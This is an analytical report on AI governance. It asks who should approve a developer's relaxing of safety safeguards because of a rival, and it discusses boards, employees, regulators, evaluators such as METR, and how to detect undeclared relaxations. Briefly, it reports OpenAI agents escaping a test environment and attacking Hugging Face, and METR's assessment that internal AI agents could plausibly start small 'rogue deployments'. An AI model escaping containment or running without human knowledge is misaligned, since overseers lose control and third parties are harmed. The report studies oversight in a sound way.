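Executives have some advantages as decision-makers. They can see failed tests, near misses and details of filters that would help attackers if they became public. They can also act quickly, which may matter when a rival changes its protections from one week to the next, as xAI did with Grok 4. Having one person sign the decision also makes it clear who is responsible, which can be lost when several committees share it.

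The argument from speed mostly supports quick decisions to tighten safeguards. OpenAI has a fast track for urgent SAG reviews, for cases where a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. Loosening a biology filter can usually wait two weeks. Cybersecurity may be an exception, because network defenders could urgently need a more permissive model if attackers already have one. Even then, OpenAI could give vetted defenders access instead of lowering the safeguard for everyone. So it seems reasonable to let executives tighten safeguards on their own but require someone else's consent to loosen them.

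Clear responsibility also depends on the public knowing who decided. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment under section 4.3, but it does not promise to name the person who approved it or to say whether the SAG objected.

The strongest of these arguments is that management has access to confidential facts, but a board can have the same access if management shares them. Whether the board's approval adds anything then depends on how much its members' interests and information differ from management's.

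### How independent the boards are

OpenAI's nonprofit board appoints and can remove the directors of the business, but the two boards have had almost the same members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted only one director, Kolter, who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the business's. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that the nonprofit have at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair, within a year of the restructuring.

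The second may be Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who announced on 9 September that he was joining the nonprofit board and the SSC. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, doesn't mention a seat on the other board. He also writes that he doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so a management team looking for a compliant director probably wouldn't have chosen him.

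Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations. She also chairs the board. Anthropic's policy does not require directors who are executives or relatives of executives to abstain from a vote on marginal risk.

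Kolter can attend all meetings of the business's board as an observer, and he receives the same information as its directors. But SSC members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help with oversight. They depend largely on what management notices and passes on.

Management itself was slow to notice a serious problem in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*,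 relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which may also have changed the quality of the reports that reach the SAG and the SSC. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

A board would depend even more on management when judging a competitor exception, because the evidence would concern another company's model. If staff showed the directors only the tests that went badly, the directors could not easily find out about the others.

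**Financial interest.** Chief executives have an obvious financial conflict of interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, a figure that may include some options. Each one-dollar change in the share price therefore changes the value of his holding by roughly $245 million. This doesn't mean he would put money before safety, and he has since delayed the training of a model. But a person chosen to judge neutrally would not have such a large financial stake in the decision.

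Some directors have smaller conflicts. Two of OpenAI's recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. The business's board decides for itself whether such a relationship compromises a director's independence. The nonprofit also has a financial interest, since its stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $200 billion and a decision that hurt the company would leave the nonprofit less to spend on charitable work.

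The LTBT does best on this test. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its special share carries no economic rights. But financial independence doesn't help trustees spot a bad argument about pathogens or hacking. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the trustees will need their new power to request external reviews.

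OpenAI's directors have the stricter legal duty on paper. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public-benefit purpose.

OpenAI's rule that directors consider nothing but the mission only partly limits the competitor exception. A director couldn't vote for weaker filters to raise revenue, but could vote for them in the sincere belief that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of a careless rival. The rule allows this because the collective-action argument is a claim about the mission. The memorandum also applies the rule to directors and doesn't mention the executive who makes the first decision.

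Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading in November. Ordinary shareholders can't easily take control of the company, because together they have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the board. Anthropic also warned them that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which should make it somewhat easier for directors to defend a costly delay.

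The pressure is more likely to come from founders and employees inside the company, whose wealth now changes daily with the share price. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate its own improvement. A board that has approved that plan may find it hard to insist on a long delay.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing. California has some protection because OpenAI must promptly give the attorney general any material amendment to the contract and must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

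### November 2023

A board with the legal power to make a decision can still be forced to reverse it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

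The directors who dismissed Altman had that power but lacked support from the employees, many of whom were expecting to sell shares in a deal that the dismissal put at risk. The board had also given the employees almost no reasons to take its side.

Boards can sometimes refuse management. Dismissing a popular chief executive is about the most drastic thing a board can do, while refusing to lower a filter affects one product for a few weeks. Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's executives now accept these smaller refusals. A long delay while a rival took OpenAI's customers would be a harder test, and might well unite management, investors and staff against the board, as in 2023. Such an alliance may have formal power at Anthropic, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the LTBT.

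### Employees as a check

Employees are often the first to know that a justification is weak, because they ran the tests and some may have worked for the rival. OpenAI's staff can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the full text of each Risk Report and the rest of its regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff received the full text.

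Anthropic's safety framework has more detailed rules on complaints than OpenAI's. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The board hears about reports every quarter, and promptly if Anthropic substantiates one that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The framework has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the same decisions as the RSO. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports against retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to investigate reports but leaves the procedure to a separate Raising Concerns Policy.

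These channels are designed for reporting breaches of the rules, and abusing a competitor clause might not be a breach. If an Anthropic employee reports that marginal risk clearly played a major role in a decision, the RSO can answer that interpreting that phrase is the RSO's job. An OpenAI employee who thinks the rise in overall risk is meaningful has a similar problem, because the framework leaves that assessment to the company.

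The employees most likely to object also have to be confident that they will keep their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The title quotes a member of Congress who saw the dismissals as retaliation. OpenAI denied this. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

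Outsiders don't have the evidence to settle the dispute. But even if OpenAI is right about the three researchers, their colleagues may become more cautious. That would be a particular problem for competitor exceptions, because evidence about a rival's model or OpenAI's own filters will often be confidential. The researchers addressed an open letter to the board, the SSC and the SAG only after they had lost their jobs.

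Others leave by choice. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned that month and called the company's culture "broken", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports. A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes someone who could have objected to the next decision from inside. Employees also aren't neutral as a group, since most sided with the chief executive in 2023 and many at both companies own shares.

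### What a board would need

A board's approval is a real check only if the company must obtain it before lowering a safeguard. Directors also need the power to demand a vote, so that an executive can't avoid one by calling the competitor argument minor. The SSC may already have both powers under its unpublished contract. Anthropic's board and the LTBT have the power of prior approval over some Risk Reports, but no explicit right to decide that a report needs their approval.

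They would then need to see the whole case, with every test that staff ran on the rival's model, including those that found nothing wrong, and any objections from the SAG or other employees. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive should help them interpret it. The SSC would need its own small technical staff, and the LTBT would need to receive the external review before voting. Executives, their relatives and directors whose companies buy the model should answer questions but not vote.

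Finally, directors have to be able to refuse and keep their seats. The 2023 board explained itself badly and lost employees' support within days. A committee that gave its reasons to staff, and published as much of them as it safely could, would be harder to portray as a few outsiders wrecking the company. It should also publish how many exceptions it has been asked to approve and how many it has refused. If it never refuses, the public might reasonably wonder whether its approval means anything, though the company may have stopped making bad requests because the committee is strict.

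## Giving the decision to regulators or independent evaluators

Even if a company's board can overrule its chief executive, it can't inspect a competitor, so it has to judge the competitor using evidence that the company's own staff collected. A regulator or independent evaluator might be able to inspect both companies, and it need not own shares in either.

Outside oversight can mean three powers, and a body can hold one without the others. It could confirm facts about the rival, for example that its model has High capability in biology and hardly any filters. It could review the firm's reasoning, including the claim that weaker safeguards would barely raise total risk. Or it could permit or forbid the firm to weaken its safeguards. CAISI confirms facts whenever it tests a Chinese model, but it has no authority over what OpenAI does with the results.

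### Which outsiders could hold which power

Independent evaluators test models and examine how developers manage risk, so they are well placed to confirm facts and review reasoning. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in its February Risk Report that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company could ask for the same kind of review of a competitor exception, but it could still go ahead afterwards.

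An auditor checks whether a company has followed a stated rule. It could check whether OpenAI ran the tests it claims to have run on a rival's model, kept the results that showed no problem, and announced the adjustment before making it. That would be useful, but an audit firm is probably no better than a board at deciding whether a rise in yearly risk from 2.1% to 2.5% is meaningful.

Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers belong to, could agree on a common test for "comparable safeguards", a phrase OpenAI uses without defining. Letting such a body grant exceptions would be unwise, because its members might all want the same one.

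Only a public authority can force two companies to hand over evidence and then forbid one of them to act. It may lack the expertise, although CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 within a week. It could hire evaluators to establish the facts and then make the decision itself.

Anthropic accepts much of this in principle. In its policy, it says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies might do this by voluntary agreement until governments arrange it. Under its commitments related to competitors, however, Anthropic still makes the judgment itself.

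### What current law allows

Neither the European Union nor California requires a developer to get permission before it relies on a competitor clause, and New York's new law won't either. The three jurisdictions differ mainly in what a developer must disclose and what officials can do afterwards.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly risks of large-scale harm across the Union. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead with a model only if it meets them. The chapter has no explicit provision that makes a risk acceptable because a rival is taking a bigger one, but it doesn't clearly forbid that reasoning,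 so a developer could try to write it into its criteria.

The chapter does allow some comparisons with other models. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A developer can also do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, and OpenAI lists this among its reasons for not updating a safety report. But the earlier model must have acceptable risks, so a developer could not use a careless rival's model for this comparison.

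When a developer changes its framework, it must record how and why, and send the unredacted version to the European AI Office within five business days. The office can't veto the change. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. If an evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can request further safeguards. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine one that refuses. These powers are the closest current law comes to letting a regulator forbid a relaxation, but the Commission would usually use them after the weaker filter was already in use, and they cover only the European market.

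California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. The law does not address whether a rival's conduct can justify accepting more risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that frontier developers build. So a developer can't exclude a risk from the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot would give the same answer.

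A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but no official has to approve the change. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's approach closely, including the duty to justify material changes. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its rivals were doing, but the final version dropped that ban.

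The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. That suggests the bill relies on disclosure rather than approval, but the label doesn't show how it treats rivals' conduct or changes to a framework. Anyone planning to invoke an exception in Illinois would need to check the enacted wording on both points.

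The disclosure duties could miss competitor exceptions. OpenAI's clause isn't in the document it wrote to comply with SB 53, so the company could perhaps rewrite section 4.3 without owing California a justification, provided the compliance document stayed accurate. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, which thezvi takes as evidence that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". A company that only uses an existing clause might not owe a justification either, because it hasn't changed its framework.

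California's rule against misleading statements is harder to avoid because it isn't limited to one document. If OpenAI publicly claimed to be more protective than a rival and had no reasonable basis for saying so, it could face a penalty no matter where the claim appeared. But someone would first have to learn that the claim was wrong, and no law currently requires an outsider to check it. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek advice from external experts when it assesses risks or decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

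### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei proposed this for every frontier developer in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his explanation that such a team could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims.

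Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access in October. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) relays Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. However, bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only examine and publish.

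According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits.

METR is so far the only evaluator at this level. Members of Anthropic's middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Members of the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. This is awkward for competitor exceptions because biology is the area where a rival's weak filters are most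 likely to matter, and the biology specialists currently need Anthropic's permission to publish their findings. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

Much less is public about OpenAI's arrangements. A Reuters report carried by NDTV says that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. thezvi welcomes both companies' commitments but thinks neither is providing the full access it promised.

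The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September, extends part of this idea to more of the industry. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and a company could keep that pledge by hiring a firm to check its internal controls without asking it about a competitor. An auditor reviewing a competitor exception would still need a standard to audit against, and OpenAI's phrase "rigorously confirm" barely provides one.

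By the end of November 2026, an outsider had real access to at least one company and had used earlier access to criticise its reasoning, but no outsider could refuse an exception in advance.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Anthropic has proposed giving a public authority that power, or something close to it. In June 2026 it published a framework for federal law under which qualified third parties would test the most capable models for four kinds of danger, and an agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. The Decoder reports that Amodei compared the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they carry passengers. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

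Amodei went further in November with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before general release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or third parties it authorises, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could block its training, internal use or release under a clear procedure.
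- Developers would give independent evaluators access close to that of employees.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

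None of this is law, but Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it. Besides admitting METR, it is trying out a 14-day wait during which a newly trained frontier model can help with safety and security work but not with making its successor more capable. It has also delayed training its next model.

The fifth principle matters most for competitor clauses. Neither Mynavi News nor La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* mentions an exception for developers whose rivals are less careful. If a law like this bound every developer in the country, it would remove most of the reason for such an exception, because a firm that stopped to improve its safeguards would no longer be stopping alone. Amodei seems to accept that companies shouldn't be left to decide these things. thezvi quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies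 as a complete solution".

Critics doubt that Anthropic will push to give regulators this decision. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals, but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and restricted the government's ability to block a dangerous model except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. An agency under those limits could hardly ever stop a competitor exception, because slightly weakening a filter rarely poses a risk of imminent catastrophic harm.

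thezvi supports the principles and asks who would give them teeth. It is hard to specify a risk assessment that a reluctant company couldn't game. A legal duty to justify a competitor exception would have the same weakness if officials only checked that the company had filed a document.

### Comparing safeguards that rivals can't see

The strongest argument for letting a regulator or independent evaluator decide is that it could have access to several companies at once. Two companies that see only their own safeguards in full could each sincerely conclude that the other is less careful, and both could then relax their safeguards. An outsider with access to both could test them with the same attacks and would know that at least one company was mistaken.

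In the earlier example, two independent warning signs of the kind found in news reports raised an analyst's suspicion of a rival from 10% to 64%. Suppose instead that an evaluator compares the two companies' full systems directly and gets the right answer 95% of the time. Of 1,000 rivals, 100 of which have weaker safeguards, the evaluator would correctly flag 95 of those 100 and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. A flagged rival would then have a 68% chance of having weaker safeguards, slightly more than the 64% from two warning signs. If the comparison were right 99% of the time, the chance would be 92%, which is closer to rigorous confirmation. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that access to the full systems helps a great deal only if the test is also very accurate.

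An outside body that received every developer's requests for exceptions could also add up the risk they create and refuse any request that would take the total over a fixed limit. A single developer can't do this because it can't see the small relaxations that its competitors make in private.

Competing AI developers have given the same independent evaluator access to their internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them very robust.

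This is the kind of access that a judge of competitor exceptions would need, but the exercise did not produce the comparisons between companies that the judge would have to make. METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons of companies' capabilities or safety. Any participant could also have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and the public might never have known. A company with poor safeguards would be most tempted to leave. METR calls the exercise a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability, and thinks future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

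Evaluators can therefore get access to several firms, but that access won't settle when competitor exceptions apply unless the companies, or a law, also require the evaluators to compare the firms.

### Objections to outside decisions

An outside evaluator working at METR's pace could confirm a fact about a rival months after it stopped being true. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was speeding up its own research drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and came out in November, after the review period had ended. xAI changed Grok 4's filters within a week of release.

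Some questions can be answered faster. Governments tested Kimi K3 in a week because anyone could use it, and evaluators who already work inside a company need less preparation. Existing safeguards would also stay in place during a review, so waiting would usually hurt the company's sales rather than public safety. Even in cybersecurity, the decision-maker could give vetted defenders temporary access while it considers the rest of the request. Approvals could expire after a month or two, since the facts behind them may change.

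Regulators and independent evaluators need information that would also help competitors and attackers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because explaining what had sped up Anthropic's AI R&D could show others how to go faster.

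Leaks are also a risk. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but an organisation holding the secrets of four leading developers would be a very attractive target.

Competitor exceptions may be easier to assess than research speed in this respect. The evaluator needs to know how well filters, monitoring and security work, and it can often report that without explaining how the model was built. For example, a report that a rival's safeguards stopped 40% of a set of attacks and OpenAI's stopped 95% would reveal little about either model's architecture. It would show attackers which safeguards are weaker, so the evaluator might have to give the exact figures only to the two companies and a regulator. The ban on customer data could matter more, because data on real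 misuse would help show whether attackers turned away by one company move to another.

**Dependence on developers.** An evaluator that offends a company may not be invited back. METR admits that its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

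Funding seems to be a smaller problem for METR than access. It runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. A consultancy that hoped to sell other services to the same company would be in a weaker position. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company but says only that their income shouldn't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so an evaluator that got most of its revenue from AI developers might qualify.

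METR has published unwelcome findings despite depending on developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This came out when Anthropic was about to hold its initial public offering. But Anthropic had chosen METR and could choose another evaluator next time. A legal right of access would remove most of this dependence, especially if a regulator assigned the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all developers.

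Moving the decision to a public authority replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. KSL notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. An official who thinks the country must stay ahead of China might approve any exception request that cites a Chinese model. Another government might refuse a justified request because it dislikes the company.

Splitting the powers would help. A technical body could confirm the facts and publish its finding, so a minister who overrode it would have to do so openly. Fixed terms for the decision-makers and written reasons that a court could review would also make it harder to do favours quietly. These measures wouldn't make a regulator neutral, but a firm's executives aren't neutral either, and the regulator wouldn't profit from approving an exception.

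Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce or when to sell it, and an agreement between developers to hold back models could look like such an agreement. In September, Amodei said that some forms of coordination on pace were "legally challenging" and would need government support. An evaluator that worked with several companies could also pass commercially sensitive plans between them.

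The evaluator can avoid much of the legal risk by answering a narrow question. For example, OpenAI would learn only whether a rival's biology safeguards met a fixed standard on a given date, and nothing about the rival's prices or next release. Each company would decide on its own whether to ask. An industry body that collectively approved its members' exceptions would be far riskier legally, because competitors would be making decisions about each other's products. The safest arrangement is probably a statute requiring an agency to do the comparison.

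An American agency has the authority to decide whether an American company can invoke a competitor exception to its safeguards, even when the competitor is Chinese. The agency can't order the Chinese developer to open its systems, so it lacks evidence about them, but so does the company asking for the exception.

The gap is small for open-weight models, as CAISI showed by testing GLM-5.2. For a closed model that a foreign company uses only internally, an agency may be able to draw on intelligence that no private firm has. If it can't, it should say that nobody has confirmed the trigger. Anthropic suggests that countries harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Otherwise, a developer might ask for its exception in the most lenient country.

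### Allowing no exception at all

Some people think nobody, inside or outside the company, should grant these exceptions. The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. During the pause, an American developer couldn't use a rival's progress as a reason to continue.

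Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to case-by-case approval. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approval would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the problem is worse for competitor exceptions, because the regulator has to assess two companies' models and estimate how people would move between them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

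One can also accept frontier development and still reject the exception. Many objections to outside decisions arise because the decision-maker has to investigate a rival. If a rival's conduct could never justify weaker safeguards, nobody would need to pass secrets between competitors or guess what a Chinese laboratory is doing. The regulator would only have to judge whether the developer's own safeguards were good enough. The airline example in the work of Williams and colleagues is meant to work this way, and Amodei's fifth principle appears to as well.

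A firm bound by such a rule could still drop a safeguard that turned out to be useless if it showed that its model was safe enough without it, roughly as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The rule would block a change only when the model remains dangerous and the developer wants to weaken its safeguards because another company's model is worse.

A strict rule would probably need to keep the EU code's security exemption for models less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption is easier to justify than most competitor exceptions because published weights can't be recalled and outsiders can test them without permission.

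## Detecting an exception that nobody has declared

Even a rule that allowed no exceptions would work only if someone noticed when a developer made one. A developer has little reason to declare an exception if it can get the same result more quietly. OpenAI, for example, could avoid the conditions in section 4.3 by rewriting the rule or interpreting it loosely.

### Has anyone used a competitor clause?

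No developer is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause, though the evidence is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

Anthropic's old footnote, which let it lower its safeguards if a rival was reckless, was in force from October 2024 to February 2026. Anthropic's dated public list of policy updates covers that whole period, and no entry mentions using the footnote. Anthropic has used the list to admit fairly small lapses, such as a round of tests that finished three days late, so the lack of an entry is some evidence that it never used the footnote.

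OpenAI promised to acknowledge an adjustment publicly but didn't say where, so the acknowledgement could be one sentence in a long system card. To be confident that no developer has relied on a rival's conduct, somebody would have to search every OpenAI system card since April 2025 and every Anthropic Risk Report since February 2026 for passages that cite other companies' models to justify a decision.

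Two known cases don't qualify as undeclared exceptions. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, but it needed no exception because gpt-oss was below the High threshold. The argument that METR reviewed in Anthropic's February Risk Report was about absolute risk and covered only one threat.

Even a complete search could miss an exception, because both companies can redact what they publish and OpenAI can count rivals' models under section 4.2 without saying so. A passage about competitors might also be only background. To tell whether it affected the company's conclusion, a reader would have to check whether the conclusion still held without it.

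### Quieter ways to lower protection

A developer can lower its protections without invoking a competitor exception by rewriting its framework, raising a threshold, narrowing the threats that its safeguards must stop, or taking rivals' models into account when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders can hardly detect the last of these unless the company explains its reasoning, but the others show up in dated documents. Anthropic's changes are fairly easy to study because it keeps earlier versions of its policy online.

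In October 2024, Anthropic in effect raised a threshold in its safety policy. The first version automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which only prompts more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that these abilities, at the level it originally described, did not call for the stronger safeguards.

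In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that its ASL-3 security standard, part of a stricter set of protections, had to guard against. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. This may well be right, but Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections that same month, so it loosened the standard just as it had to meet it.

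Anthropic also relaxed its testing deadline after missing it. Its first policy required a round of tests every three months, and the new version extended the interval to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has a good reason for relaxing a deadline it has just missed.

Anthropic did not mention competitors in its reasons for any of these changes, so there is no good evidence that they were competitor exceptions. But a company could make similar edits and give similar reasons if it wanted to respond to a rival without admitting it.

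### How to check

An outsider can check for undeclared exceptions in four steps:

1. **Compare the dated versions.** For each danger, write down the threshold, the attackers the safeguards must stop, the safeguards themselves, and what the company must do if they aren't ready.
2. **Match the versions to release decisions.** Find out which version applied when the company released each model, then ask whether the previous version would have allowed the release. If it wouldn't have, the change had a practical effect.
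3. **Sort the stated reasons.** A company may cite new evidence about the danger, the cost or difficulty of a safeguard, or the conduct of rivals. Only the last of these openly makes the change a competitor exception.
4. **Check what happened to the safeguards.** A company can weaken its written duty and keep the same filters, or keep the duty and let the filters get worse.

The first step requires the full texts, because a company's own summaries can be misleading. On its website, Anthropic described two updates to its policy in April 2026 and said that neither significantly changed the substance. The changelog inside the policy lists three changes, and in it Anthropic acknowledged that one, to the threshold for automated research, involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic's list also includes marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but none for the large ones of October 2024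 and February 2026, though a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would probably be unreadable.

Comparing tables of contents is sometimes enough to show where to look. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", and the current version has no section with that title.

| Change to Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's stated reason | Does the reason involve rivals? |
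|---|---|---|
| October 2024: a self-copying model triggers more tests, not stronger safeguards | The abilities described did not need stronger safeguards | No |
| October 2024: tests every six months instead of three | Better tests | No |
| May 2025: security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to harm than theft, and few employees could steal a model | No |
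| February 2026: no general duty to stop if safeguards aren't ready | One firm can't control total risk; thresholds are ambiguous; governments are slow; some safeguards are beyond one firm | Yes |
| May 2026: new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | A better match to the threat | No |
| July 2026: steady or slowing AI progress does not cross the threshold for automated research | The threshold should identify runaway acceleration | No |

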